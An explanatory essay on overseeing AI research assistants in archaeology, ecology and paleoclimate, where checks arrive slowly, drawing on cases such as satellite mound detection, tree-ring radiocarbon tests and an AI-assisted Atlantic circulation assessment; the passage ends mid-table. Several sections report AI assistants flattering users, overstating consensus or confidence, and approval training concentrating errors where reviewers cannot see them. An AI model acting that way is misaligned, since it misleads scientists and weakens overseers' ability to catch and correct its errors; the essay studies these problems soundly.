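# Overseeing AI research assistants in sciences where ground truth arrives slowly or never

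## When a claim about the past or the living world can be checked

An AI research assistant is an AI system, usually a language model with software tools, that carries out one or more steps of research and reports a result. It may do something as small as marking likely ruins on a satellite photograph, or it may take a question in plain English and produce a written paper. Archaeologists, ecologists and paleoclimatologists (who study the climate of times before thermometers) now use such systems. Much of what these scientists study happened once, long ago or over a very large area, so the ground truth, meaning the actual facts in a form that claims can be scored against, tends to arrive late or not at all. For example, an archaeologist who misreads a ruined village may retire before anyone digs there and can discover the mistake.

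### What the assistants do

In *AI-ming backwards*, Pistola, Orrù and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to look for tells in the district of Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad. Tells are mounds that build up where people rebuild their houses on one spot for centuries. Farms, canals and towns have erased much of the landscape in the district, so the team also trained the network on CORONA photographs, taken by American reconnaissance satellites between 1960 and 1972. The best version was right on 18 of 20 test images. It also assigned high probabilities to eight places that the archaeologists had passed over. Field teams visited them in January 2023 and January 2024 and confirmed four as ancient sites from the potsherds on the surface.

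Four out of eight is worse than in the test, where seven of the eight images the network flagged did contain a mound. This is probably partly because archaeologists had already spotted the test mounds by eye but had overlooked the eight new places. Of the 88 places the archaeologists had picked out themselves, 77 turned out to be sites.

Some systems in ecology do more of the work in one go. Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Autonomous Discovery in Geoscientific Data Archives*, describe PANGAEA-GPT, a team of language-model agents that finds data in PANGAEA, a public archive of over 400,000 datasets, and then writes and runs the code to analyse them. They asked it to compare jellyfish diversity in the Norwegian Sea and the Irminger Sea, using the catches of a 2013 cruise. For each station the system computed the Shannon-Wiener index,

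H′ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of species i in the catch. The index is zero when one species makes up the whole catch, and it grows as more species share the catch more evenly. The western stations averaged 0.81 and the eastern ones 0.35, a gap that would rarely arise by chance if the two seas were alike (p = 0.0014). Along the way the program tried to divide by zero, because some species were missing from some catches, and the agent used the error message to repair the code. A badly chosen dividing line between the two seas (the user had set it at 20° west) would have produced no error message at all.

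The paleoclimate example, PaleoPAL, is a newer assistant that adds paleoclimate knowledge to existing language models. The US National Science Foundation is funding it from 2025 to 2027. It works inside a Jupyter notebook, a document in which many scientists write their code, and retrieves datasets, methods and workflows that suit the user's problem. *Research*, the project page of one of the groups involved, lists intended tasks that include comparing recent El Niño events with the last 10,000 years and detecting climate tipping points. On LinkedEarth's *Funding* page, the developers say that PaleoPAL will help with both data analysis and interpretation, and add, "Critical thinking still required."

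The nearest finished example comes from a neighboring field and concerns the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries heat across the Atlantic. The evidence includes climate proxies, natural records such as tree-ring width from which scientists infer past climate. Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, report how 13 climate scientists wrote an assessment of the question with an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini. The scientists rewrote the assistant's drafts, and the group covered 79 papers in about 46 person-hours.

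### A mound, a bird and two thousand years of temperature

Claims of very different kinds sit side by side in work like this, and it helps to pull a few examples apart.

The mound example extends the Abu Ghraib case. An assistant marks a low rise on an old satellite image, as the network did, but also interprets it. It reports that the rise was a farming village of the third millennium BC, whose people left when their canal silted up.

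In a hypothetical case, an assistant receives thirty years of volunteer counts of a meadow bird, along with weather records, land-use maps and sales figures for farm chemicals. It reports that the bird has declined by half and that an insecticide caused the decline by killing the insects that the chicks eat.

The reconstruction is a set of estimates of average temperature for each of the last 2,000 years. Thermometers cover only the last century or two of that, so researchers take the years for which they have both thermometer readings and climate proxies, fit a statistical relation between them, and apply the relation to the earlier years. For a single series of tree rings the simplest version is

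T = a + bW + e

where T is temperature, W is ring width, a and b are numbers fitted to the years of overlap, and e is whatever ring width fails to capture. Everything before the overlap then depends on a and b having been the same in the year 400 as in 1950. Real reconstructions combine many series. One that Michael Mann and colleagues published in 2009 drew on 1,036 series of tree rings and 102 of everything else (ice cores, corals, cave deposits, lake and sea sediments, written documents), by the count in *Ancestral origins of environmental (in)attention* (2025), an economics paper that reuses the data.

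Newer methods bring in a climate model as well. In the system behind *Top-of-atmosphere radiation over the last millennium reconstructed from proxies* (2025), a fast statistical imitation of climate models forecasts the next season. A second formula turns the forecast into what a coral, for instance, ought to have recorded, and the actual record then corrects the forecast:

new estimate = forecast + K × (actual record − expected record)

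The weight K increases as the forecast becomes less certain and the record more precise. Where climate proxies are scarce, the estimate therefore stays close to the forecast.

Here are the three examples again, with their claims sorted by when a check arrives.

| | At once | After fieldwork or some seasons | After decades | Perhaps never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mound | The rise is on the image at the stated coordinates; the cited surveys exist | People lived here in antiquity; the potsherds date from the third millennium BC | The village lasted about four centuries and then stood empty | Its people left because the canal silted up |
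| The bird | The code runs; the counts in the file fall by half | There really are fewer birds; chicks in sprayed meadows find less food | Numbers recover where farmers give up the insecticide | The insecticide, rather than drainage or a run of wet springs, caused the decline that has already happened |
| The reconstruction | The cited data series exist; the formula predicts thermometer readings that the fit left out | Trees from new places give the same curve | Ring width goes on following temperature as the climate warms | The average temperature of the year 900 lay within the stated range |

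The first column matters because language models can make up sites, artefacts and references that sound entirely plausible, as *Large Language and Multimodal Models in Archaeological Science* (2025) warns. Checking for them is dull work that people skip, though it takes only a minute or two to search for a cited survey and settle whether it exists.

Claims can also move between columns. Field teams confirmed 81 sites around Abu Ghraib, of which 31 were completely destroyed. Sherds on the surface were enough to date those 31, but there may be nothing left to excavate, so the question of how long people lived there moves from "after decades" towards "perhaps never". Claims can move the other way too, because "never" only means never with the methods now in view. Before radiocarbon dating arrived around 1950, the age of most prehistoric sites belonged in the last column.

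A check on one claim can be mistaken for a check on a related one. If the meadow bird recovers after the insecticide is banned, that is good evidence that the insecticide was holding its numbers down at the time of the ban. It is weaker evidence about what happened thirty years earlier, when farmers were also draining their meadows. The thermometer readings left out of the fit have the same limitation. They come from the same century or two as the readings used in it, so they can't test whether trees responded to warmth in the same way a thousand years earlier. This matters more if the assistant is biased. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) reports that language models overestimate historical warmth, and there are no thermometer readings from the year 900 to check such an estimate against.

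One report usually contains all four sorts of claim, and often a single sentence does. For example, an assistant might write, "The two-hectare mound on the CORONA image held a village from about 2500 BC until its canal silted up and its people moved away." Anyone with the image can measure the mound. A visit and some pottery sherds would establish the settlement and its rough date. Checking how the village ended would take excavation, probably of neighbouring sites too, and the reason people left may always be a matter of opinion. The wording is equally confident throughout, and a reader who has confirmed the first half of the sentence is likely to put some trust in the second.

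The Atlantic assessment shows the same mixture in real work. Buck and colleagues consider two corrections to the assistant's draft the most consequential. The draft had claimed "full scientific consensus" that the circulation is weakening, which the scientists contradicted. Anyone who knows the literature can do that immediately, since a few dissenting papers are enough to disprove full consensus. The draft had also given medium confidence to the claim that humans caused the weakening, and the scientists lowered this to low. That correction is a judgement about how much weight to give conflicting evidence, which a literature search can't settle and better observations may take decades to confirm.

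Buck and colleagues call problems "verification-rich" when researchers can guess, test and guess again with immediate feedback, and "verification-poor" when they can't. They note that most fields contain both. For verification-poor problems, they treat expert consensus as the ground truth. This makes scoring possible, but the consensus can be wrong about the ocean, and answers that repeat the mistake then score higher.

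### What happens when the judge cannot see the answer

Scores matter because developers use them to train these systems. A model produces many outputs, and each one gets a score, called the reward signal. Training then adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward signal is one part of oversight, which covers everything people do to find and correct errors in an AI system's work, during training and in use.

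For claims in the first column, a program can often compute the score by running the code or looking up the citation. When a claim can't be checked until an excavation ten years from now, the result will come too late to train a model today, so developers fall back on people's opinion of the work or on a second model that predicts that opinion. *ClimateAgent* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *ClimAgent* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) already take a similar approach, grading whole written reports for quality.

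How much such an opinion is worth depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper about automating AI safety research, places tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. People still judge many fuzzy tasks well. Hardly anyone could write down a rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, but people's judgements make a good reward signal. The difficult tasks are what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Reviewers' random errors would mostly cancel out over many reports, but adding reviewers doesn't help when they all err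 in the same direction.

This scale is different from the one in the table, although the two are easy to confuse. "Fewer than 500 pairs will nest on the island in 2050" has a clear criterion of success, but nobody can apply it for 24 years. Whether a chart is easy to read is a fuzzy question, but a reader can answer it immediately. The hardest cases are both fuzzy and slow or impossible to check. The average temperature in the year 900 was a definite number, but nobody can look it up, so a reviewer has to judge the method instead, which is a fuzzy task.

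Training on approval goes wrong here because it leaves in the errors that reviewers can't see. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 temperature reconstructions and 300 are wrong. In 200 of these the flaw is visible, such as a file of tree rings in reverse order. In the other 100 it is hidden, because the trees grew on dry ground and their rings followed rainfall more than temperature. Reviewers reject the 200 and approve the other 800, of which 100 are wrong. Training makes reconstructions like the approved ones more likely. If it does this perfectly and evenly, one in eight new reconstructions will be wrong, down from three in ten. This improvement is why developers use the method.

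But the reviewers now find nothing to reject, because they can't see any of the errors that remain. Suppose they also slightly prefer a smooth curve with a confident story to a ragged curve with wide margins of error. More training then produces more smooth curves, right or wrong. The share of wrong reports can rise again while approval also rises, and the approval figures would not show it. This can happen even if the assistant isn't trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues describe a general selection effect in which training on human approval concentrates a system's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

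Eight of the 13 scientists in the Atlantic study said they had noticed sycophancy, the assistant's tendency to agree with the user's views. Approval training would be expected to produce this tendency, but a survey of users can't establish its cause.

An archaeology contest from 2025 is a fairly clear example of people responding to such incentives too. OpenAI (2025) invited the public to find hidden sites in the Amazon with its models and open data, and conceded in its notes for entrants that the challenge "may not present any right or wrong answer". The winning team used GPT-4o to compare known sites with unexplored forest and named 67 patches of about a square mile each, many of them near water. Ravindranath (2025), in *Where should archaeologists dig next?*, reports that the team won $250,000 and had no plans yet to visit any of the patches. The two archaeologists on the jury praised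 the entry for combining public datasets inventively and for being easy to replicate. A team member said that the results made sense "on a common-sense level", because ancient people tended to settle near water. The team may be right, but it won for a sound-looking method and a plausible result, and an equally plausible list of 67 empty patches would have won just as easily.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main solutions. Developers can train a model on easier tasks, where they can trust the score, and rely on the skill carrying over to the hard ones. Or they can improve the score itself through scalable oversight, which refers to methods meant to let people supervise work they could not reliably judge unaided, for example by splitting a large judgement into smaller ones.

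### Reproducible, robust, replicable

Scientists can learn a lot about a result without knowing the truth by checking whether it is reproducible, robust or replicable, though they often use these terms loosely. A result is reproducible if the same data and code give it again, robust if it survives a different analysis of the same data, and replicable if new data show it too. In the bird example, a colleague who reruns the assistant's code and gets the same 50% decline has reproduced the result. Dropping the counts by inexperienced volunteers, or allowing for the weather in another way, would test whether it is robust. Replicating it would require counting birds again next spring or in another county.

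AI systems have made some of these tests much easier to run, but not others. Jessica (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, points out that anyone can now ask a coding agent to rebuild a published paper's analysis and add any variations they like, which makes testing reproducibility trivial and testing robustness nearly so. Collecting new data is as hard as it was before, because someone still has to walk the meadows, and nobody can take a second sample from a mound that no longer exists.

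A wrong conclusion can also pass all three tests. Rerunning the code on the data from the trees on dry ground will produce the same curve, and changing the statistical method quite possibly will too. New cores from the same dry hills will also produce it. The mistake is assuming that ring width there measures warmth, and none of the tests checks that assumption.

There are roughly six approaches to overseeing such work: relying on later evidence to correct errors, leaving the conclusions to people, making every analysis open and repeatable, testing and training the assistants on questions with known answers, using AI systems to check AI systems, and rewarding agreement, coherence and good marks on a rubric. Their supporters disagree about whether a reviewer can recognise a wrong conclusion, what agreement among analysts shows, and whether skill on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable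 ones.

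## Relying on later evidence to correct errors

The simplest of these approaches is to wait. Scientists have always made wrong claims about the past, and others have later found many of the mistakes, often with evidence that nobody could have obtained when the claim was published. On this view, an assistant's report is one more claim in the literature. If the report is wrong and anyone cares about it, someone will eventually find contrary evidence and want to publish it.

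Waiting for later evidence has an advantage over reviewer approval, because a model can learn what its reviewers like but can't influence what is buried at a site nobody has excavated. In principle, later evidence can expose errors that reviewers would miss as easily as errors they would catch. This only helps if the evidence survives and someone finds it before the wrong claim does harm.

### Why the past is hard to hide

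The philosopher Carol Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, argues that historical scientists test their ideas differently from experimenters, who have sometimes looked down on the historical sciences because nobody can rerun an extinction in a laboratory. Historical scientists start from puzzling traces, propose several explanations that can't all be true, and look for another trace that will tell them apart. Cleland calls such a trace a "smoking gun" if it unambiguously makes one of the available hypotheses the best explanation of the observations so far.

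One of her main examples is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Before 1980, the proposed causes included disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid. Then Luis and Walter Alvarez found about ten parts per billion of the metal iridium in the thin layer of rock that marks the extinction, where 0.3 would be normal. Iridium is more common in asteroids and deep inside the Earth, so only the asteroid and volcano explanations remained. In 1984 geologists reported extensive deposits of shocked quartz in the same layer, and by 1988 they had established that volcanoes don't produce that kind. This convinced most geologists that an asteroid had struck. Paleontologists took longer to accept it, because the fossil dates were too imprecise to show that the animals had died out suddenly. Peter Ward's 1990 work on ammonites, shelled sea creatures with a much fuller fossil record than dinosaurs, did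 a lot to persuade them.

Cleland doesn't put this success down to luck. She relies on an idea that the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. When a baseball breaks a window, glass lands all over the room, and a handful of shards is enough to work out what happened. A different handful would do just as well. If E is the event and T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are separate collections of its traces, then

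laws of nature + any one of the Tᵢ → E happened

By contrast, an event on its own usually doesn't determine what happens later. A short circuit, for example, sets a house on fire only if there is something to burn and no sprinkler. Cleland compares this asymmetry to a crime, which is easy not to commit but very hard to erase afterwards, because wiping away one footprint leaves the others.

This should reassure people who worry about an assistant's mistakes. The village in the mound example would have left pottery, hearths, burnt seeds, animal bones and silted canals. If the assistant dates the village to the wrong millennium, its report conflicts with most of this evidence, and a researcher may need to examine only one or two of the remains to notice the error.

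But Lewis's thesis requires only that the traces exist. Cleland concedes that they may be too small, scattered or complicated for anyone ever to decode. She also concedes that a smoking gun picks out the best of the hypotheses people have thought of so far, so a new idea or find can displace that hypothesis. Neither point weakens her reply to the experimenters much, but both matter more to someone who plans to publish first and rely on later evidence to correct errors.

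### A lost bet about dinosaurs

Derek Turner, also a philosopher, was more struck by how much evidence of the past is destroyed. In 2005 he described "local underdetermination". This occurs when two rival answers fit all the available evidence equally well, neither is simpler or otherwise more attractive, and what scientists know about how traces decay gives them some reason to think the tie will last. His example was the colour of dinosaurs, which he predicted we would probably never know.

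He lost the bet within a few years. In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues showed that melanosomes, the tiny pigment-holding bodies in feathers, can survive in fossils. Their shape varies with the pigment, and in 2010 another team inferred that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had reddish-brown stripes on its tail. Paleontologists had had fossil feathers since 1861 but hadn't thought to look for melanosomes in them. According to The Scientist's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years*, everyone thought Vinther was "just going off on a whim" when he first proposed the idea.

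In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, Turner (2015) revisits the mistake without becoming optimistic about knowing the past in general. The discovery shows that fossil feathers held more information than people had thought. It is little evidence about whether other questions can be answered, just as a few hopeless questions wouldn't prove that the past in general is out of reach. Turner borrows an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which a ball dropped from the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it started, so its starting point can't be inferred from where it rests. Dinosaur skin may be a similar case, because some researchers doubt that the melanosomes in reptile skin vary enough in shape to reveal a colour.

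In *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, Currie (2018) is more hopeful because he thinks scientists, whom he calls "methodological omnivores", have much more to work with than traces. They can reconstruct the bite of an extinct sabre-toothed marsupial by comparing the animal with other sabre-toothed hunters, or use a simulation to test how an extinct sea creature developed. Evidence about one event can also bear on a later event that the first helped to cause. And a rough hypothesis can show people where to look for finer evidence. For example, once geologists had accepted that ice covered much of the Earth some 700 million years ago, they could ask whether the oceans had frozen over completely, and previously uninformative traces became useful evidence.

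In a review of *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, Teru Miyake objects that Currie shows these other kinds of evidence exist but says little about how strong they are, and that weak evidence of many kinds may not make up for missing traces. Miyake also warns that a field could waste decades of research on a false working hypothesis. That danger seems greater with AI assistants that can produce a follow-up study in an afternoon.

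Turner's position is probably the most useful one here, because it implies that waiting is a better plan for some claims than for others. Later evidence has a good chance of correcting a wrong date for a village. But the meadow birds in a county in 1995 left little evidence besides some count sheets, so if the volunteers overlooked half the birds that spring, there may be nothing left that would reveal the error. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, also points out that some historical research isn't a search for a smoking gun. The temperature reconstruction is arguably an example, because it estimates a quantity, and it is hard to imagine a single trace that would settle the average temperature of the year 900.

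### How a solar storm checked the tree rings

One late check on tree-ring dates worked very well. A tree outside the tropics normally adds one ring a year, wide in good years and narrow in bad ones. Researchers match the pattern in the inner rings of living trees to the outer rings of old roof beams, then match the beams to still older wood from bogs and lakes, to build calendars thousands of years long. If every tree at a site failed to add a ring in some year, the match would still look fine, but every earlier date would be wrong.

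In 2012 Michael Mann and two colleagues argued that this had happened. The Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in April 1815, and Europe and North America had snow and frost in the summer of 1816. Some climate models produced a deeper chill than the tree rings recorded. Mann's group proposed that trees near their cold limit had stayed dormant throughout 1816 and formed no ring. For any ring older than that,

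date assigned = year of growth + number of rings missing since

so the ring that grew in 1815 would pass for 1816, and other big eruptions could have added to the error further back.

St. George and Anchukaitis (2015), in PAGES Magazine, describe how other researchers responded. A survey of 2,359 tree-ring records found that missing rings were common in the American Southwest during droughts but extremely rare in cold forests. Another team altered several records as though the ring for 1816 were missing, and the altered versions no longer matched early thermometer readings. But thermometer readings and written weather records become scarce further back, and they couldn't be used to check the tree-ring records for the early Middle Ages.

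Radiocarbon in tree rings provided a better test. Also in 2012, Fusa Miyake and colleagues reported that the radiocarbon in two Japanese cedars jumped between the rings for 774 and 775. A burst of solar particles probably caused the jump by making extra radiocarbon in the atmosphere. Trees everywhere took it in with their carbon dioxide, so the jump marks the same year's growth in all of them. If an Alpine pine calendar were missing one ring from the years since, the ring with the jump would be dated 776 instead of 775.

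Büntgen, Wacker and colleagues (2014), in *Extraterrestrial confirmation of tree-ring dating*, tried this on a pine from a peat bog 2,100 metres up in the Austrian Alps, where it is cold enough that rings might be missing. Radiocarbon rose by 1.2% from the ring dated 774 to the one dated 775, just as in Japan. They also compared the pine with every other position between the years 600 and 1000, and none fitted. At least 14 very large eruptions had taken place since 775, and none had caused the calendar to miss a year.

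Tree rings supplied the date of the jump, but the test isn't quite circular. The match would mislead only if the cedars and the pine had failed to form rings in the same number of years, and trees in mild lowlands were unlikely to miss a ring because of a cold summer. Ice cores from Greenland and Antarctica also record the burst.

Four years later, Büntgen, Wacker and colleagues (2018) extended the test to five continents in *Tree rings reveal globally coherent signature of cosmogenic radiocarbon events*. They measured 484 individual rings from 44 tree-ring records, some from around 774 and others from around 993, when a burst about half as large occurred. The radiocarbon spikes confirmed the dating of the records. They also revealed a missing ring in each of three samples, from Oregon, Albania and the Italian Alps, none of which belonged to a published calendar at the time. The Oregon ring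 was probably missing because moths had stripped the trees. A single tree can therefore still be a year out, so it remains necessary to match many trees against one another.

This check came about a century after tree-ring dating began, and it depended on things nobody could have scheduled: solar storms, a new kind of instrument that needs only a thousandth as much material as older ones, and wood that somebody had kept. Some of the samples came from fieldwork done several decades earlier, and Büntgen and colleagues complain that many institutes have no room to store such wood. The check has since proved useful elsewhere. *Evidence for European presence in the Americas in ad 1021* (2021) describes how researchers found the 993 spike in wood cut by Norse settlers, then counted the rings from the spike to the bark edge to find the year the trees were felled.

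The spike can show when a ring grew but not whether its width recorded warmth or rainfall, so the trees on dry ground, with their misleading temperature curve, would have passed the test too.

### Who came first to the Americas

For much of the twentieth century, most archaeologists believed that the first people south of the North American ice sheets arrived roughly 13,000 years ago and made Clovis points, spearheads named after a town in New Mexico. The decisive evidence against this view came from a single, unusually well-preserved site, Monte Verde in southern Chile, where a layer of peat had protected wooden tools, the remains of huts, and potatoes. The site came to light in the 1970s, but the field generally accepted the evidence only some twenty years later, in 1997, after a group of specialists, including sceptics, travelled to Chile and agreed that people had lived there about 14,500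 years ago.

Even this may need correcting. Dunham (2026), in *Researchers defend older age of key archaeological site in Chile*, reports that in March 2026 Todd Surovell and colleagues dated Monte Verde to between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. They described a layer of volcanic ash, about 11,000 years old, beneath the traces of the settlement. In August two groups replied. Tom Dillehay, who has studied the site since the 1970s, says that nobody who worked there saw such a layer, and that Surovell's evidence comes from the surrounding geology. Surovell stands by the younger date.

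If Surovell is right, archaeologists gave up a false belief partly because of a false date, but they were still right to give it up. *North America's oldest human footprints tell a tale of ice age chaos* (Paul, 2026) reports a new analysis that supports an age of about 23,500 to 21,700 years for the human footprints at White Sands, New Mexico. This is much as Lewis would lead one to expect, since the dating of the footprints doesn't depend on anything in Chile. The timing remains unsettled, though. *DNA Puts Humans in the Americas* (Lee, 2026) describes a review of genetic research that also puts people on the continent during the last ice age, but no earlier than 21,000 years ago. That is slightly too late for the footprints, unless the people who made them left no living descendants.

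Some errors are corrected much sooner. In 2017 F. Y. Wang and colleagues reported another radiocarbon spike, in 3372 BCE, from a single buried tree in China. A little over three years later, Jull, Panyushkina and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid 14C excursion at 3372-3371 BCE not observed at two different locations*, looked for it elsewhere and didn't find it. Büntgen and colleagues had listed it as a possible event in 2018, and four of the scientists on that paper later helped to test it. The idea about missing rings was first tested with radiocarbon after only two years.

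In the quick cases, the deciding evidence was already in a collection, and researchers with the right instrument wanted the answer. The Clovis correction had to wait for a lucky find, and then for people to change their minds. These figures also make correction look faster than it is, because they necessarily leave out errors that nobody has caught yet.

### More claims than anyone can test

In all of these cases, a few research groups argued over a few claims. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes a different situation, in which AI agents make hypotheses easy to produce while testing stays slow and expensive, so the gap between the two is widening in most disciplines. Automated laboratories may help some fields, but they can't speed up anything that needs time to grow, and a dig or a breeding season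 has no obvious laboratory equivalent.

Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities where they run their experiments. Google DeepMind, which builds AI research agents, expects this shortage to worsen as untested hypotheses pile up. Its forecast is about science in general, and a hypothesis waiting for a test does less harm than a published one. Still, archaeologists and ecologists depend on seasons and permits, so they probably find it no easier than most scientists to get hypotheses tested.

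A little arithmetic shows how quickly this can get out of hand. Suppose the archaeologists of one region can visit k = 50 possible sites a year. They used to propose about 50, so they kept up. An assistant now proposes c = 500. After t years,

sites waiting = (c − k) × t

which comes to 4,500 after ten years, or 90 years' worth of visits. If half of the assistant's proposals are wrong, as four out of eight were at Abu Ghraib, about 2,250 of the places on the waiting list are not sites. The archaeologists are as good at correcting errors as they ever were, but a given error now has one chance in ten of meeting them.

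Someone who favors waiting could reply that most of those errors don't matter, because scientists test the claims that others want to build on, and a wrongly identified mound that nobody mentions again does no harm. This argument has some merit, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* observes that scientists are unlikely to pay for tests of AI-generated hypotheses without good reason to expect a result.

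But people use dull claims in bulk. Someone will use the list of 5,000 sites to estimate how many people lived near rivers in the third millennium BC. If the assistant tends to see mounds near water that aren't there, the estimate will be too high, and no individual false mound will look important enough to visit. The archaeologists could deal with much of this by choosing their 50 visits at random. They could then estimate the share of false sites to within about 14 percentage points either way, though nearly all of the false sites would stay on the list. They would also have to spend a season on places that nobody finds especially interesting, which is hard to get funded.

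### Corrections that never reach the assistant

AI research assistants may go on repeating an error after scientists have corrected it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, Matthew Magnani and Jon Clindaniel (2025) tested this with Neanderthals, about whom scientists have repeatedly changed their minds since the nineteenth century. They wrote four prompts about Neanderthal daily life and ran each a hundred times, using DALL-E 3 for pictures and GPT-3.5 for text (SciTechDaily). In some of the prompts, they explicitly asked for scientific accuracy. They compared the results with abstracts of scholarly work published between 1923 and 2023, of which there were 2,063 according to McMillan in The Debrief's *AI Is Rewriting Human History*.

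The text most resembled scholarship from the early 1960s, and the pictures most resembled scholarship from the late 1980s and early 1990s. About half of the text didn't fit current knowledge, and for one prompt more than 80% didn't. The pictures showed hunched, hairy men, with few women or children. Some scenes included glass and metal.

These results probably mix a few different problems. The glass and metal can't come from outdated scholarship, because archaeologists in the 1960s also knew that Neanderthals had neither. The dates measure resemblance, so a simple story about people around a fire may look like an abstract from 1962 partly because scientists then wrote in plainer language. The hunched posture is a clearer case of the model reproducing an old idea that scientists had dropped.

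Both models are also old. The project began in 2023, and Magnani says that a repeat might give different results if newer systems have absorbed more recent research. No repeat with current models seems to have been published. Current assistants often search the literature while they work, which GPT-3.5 did not do in this study, so they could find a correction published last month. Their searches could still favour old material. Magnani and Clindaniel suspect that paywalls contributed to the bias in the models they studied, because older and freely available texts are easier for developers to collect. Paywalls can also block search tools. Clindaniel recommends making scholarly articles and datasets accessible to AI systems.

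Access alone won't be enough, because the assistant also has to weigh what it finds. Nearly three decades of books and articles, for example, give Monte Verde's age as 14,500 years, and only a handful of texts from 2026 give a younger one. An assistant that goes by the number of texts will confidently report 14,500 years whether or not Surovell is right, because the count mainly reflects how long that date has been in print. An assistant taught to prefer the newest paper would have removed the site from the list of early settlements in March and perhaps restored it in August. A good answer would give both dates, mention the disputed ash layer, and leave the question open for now.

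## Leaving the conclusions to people

While scientists wait for later evidence, wrong conclusions stay in the literature. Another approach is to give assistants only limited work that a person can check, such as finding papers, writing code or turning old reports into tables. Scientists then decide what the results mean and take responsibility for those conclusions. In the mound example, the assistant would report a low rise at certain coordinates, and an archaeologist would judge whether it was a village and, if so, why its people left.

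### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Language models learn mostly from text, and much of what scientists know is never written down. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on research in laboratories and in the field. The interviewees doubted that AI could match their tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into words. For example, some scientists who make fuel capsules for nuclear fusion experiments can feel through their tools whether a capsule is right.

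None of the 12 was an archaeologist, but a similar case could arise in archaeology. An archaeologist might know that an old survey team skipped the eastern fields because the farmer kept dogs. An assistant with only the published map would treat those fields as empty. Ai2, a nonprofit AI laboratory, had a similar problem in medical research. Its hypothesis-finding system proposed ideas that looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense until the researchers added what they knew.

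Writing more down can close some of this gap. The scientists Hou and colleagues interviewed outlined an assistant that would collect a laboratory's unwritten know-how. But somebody has to realise that the dogs matter before they can tell the assistant about them, and often nobody does until a result looks odd to someone who was there.

### Someone to answer for it

The second reason is responsibility, and it would apply even to a very accurate assistant. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argue that AI systems shouldn't be authors of scientific papers because nobody can hold them morally responsible. They compare an AI system to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop and whose parent has to answer for the damage. Current AI agents also cause things to happen, but Resnik and colleagues see too little evidence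 that these agents understand moral duties or are motivated to follow them, and leave open whether future systems might.

This means the human authors must oversee the agent closely, disclose what it did, and answer for the work after publication, including correcting or retracting it. If an agent has done so much that no person qualifies as an author, Resnik and colleagues want people to contribute more, preferably from the start.

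A signature doesn't make a conclusion true, and a busy scientist could sign without reading. Resnik and colleagues would call that reckless, and US federal rules allow institutions to treat reckless conduct as research misconduct. The threat of a misconduct finding should discourage some people, but it is weaker in sciences where errors take decades to surface, if they surface at all.

Responsibility matters more when a decision can't be undone. In *Archaeology in the AI Era*, Kansa (2026) criticises a plan by the US Advisory Council on Historic Preservation to speed up its work with AI. The council oversees reviews of how building projects would affect historic places. Kansa, technology director of the archaeological data publishing service Open Context, thinks discussion among the people affected is the whole point of these reviews, so automating it would defeat their purpose.

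### Feeling that one understands

A scientist can also sincerely accept responsibility without understanding what she is signing. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes three illusions that AI tools may encourage.

People with the illusion of explanatory depth think they can explain something in more detail than they can. A scientist whose model predicts an outcome with 97% accuracy may feel that she knows why it happens, but a model can predict well without resembling the real process. Scientists with the illusion of exploratory breadth believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. Archaeologists who relied on satellite detection, for example, would learn a lot about people who built in mud brick and little about herders, whose camps leave no mound.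 Scientists with the illusion of objectivity believe that a tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects the views of its developers and training data.

The evidence for the first illusion is mostly indirect. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher after learning that scientists understood it, and others in which people mistook what they could look up online for what they knew. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of people who are surprised to find they can't explain how a toilet works. Scientists may do better in their own specialty. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and that formal models and preregistration (writing down a hypothesis and an analysis plan in advance) can reveal what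 scientists don't understand. Preregistration is harder to rely on in archaeology or paleoclimate, where the data have often been public for years and the scientist may already know roughly what they show.

### What practitioners ask for

The most detailed instructions come from ecology. At the National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis in California, junior researchers were relying on AI they didn't fully understand, while some senior researchers doubted it could be trusted at all, according to The Current's *A field guide for the Wild West of AI-assisted science* (2026). Twenty-two people connected with the center agreed on the rules in King, Abowd and colleagues (2026). *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development* illustrates each rule with the Wildfire Resilience Index, which combines satellite images, vegetation maps and social data into a score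 for how well places can withstand fire. Six of the ten rules concern checking.

| Rule | What it asks of scientists | What the wildfire team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand your domain | Know the subject and methods well enough to guide the tool, or work with someone who does | The lead scientist, who had over ten years' experience, made every major decision |
| 4. Limit access | Let an agent reach only the files it needs | Confined agents to the project's own folders |
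| 6. Manage long conversations | Start again when the task changes, because accuracy drops as a session gets longer | Restarted with a short summary when the model began to ignore earlier results |
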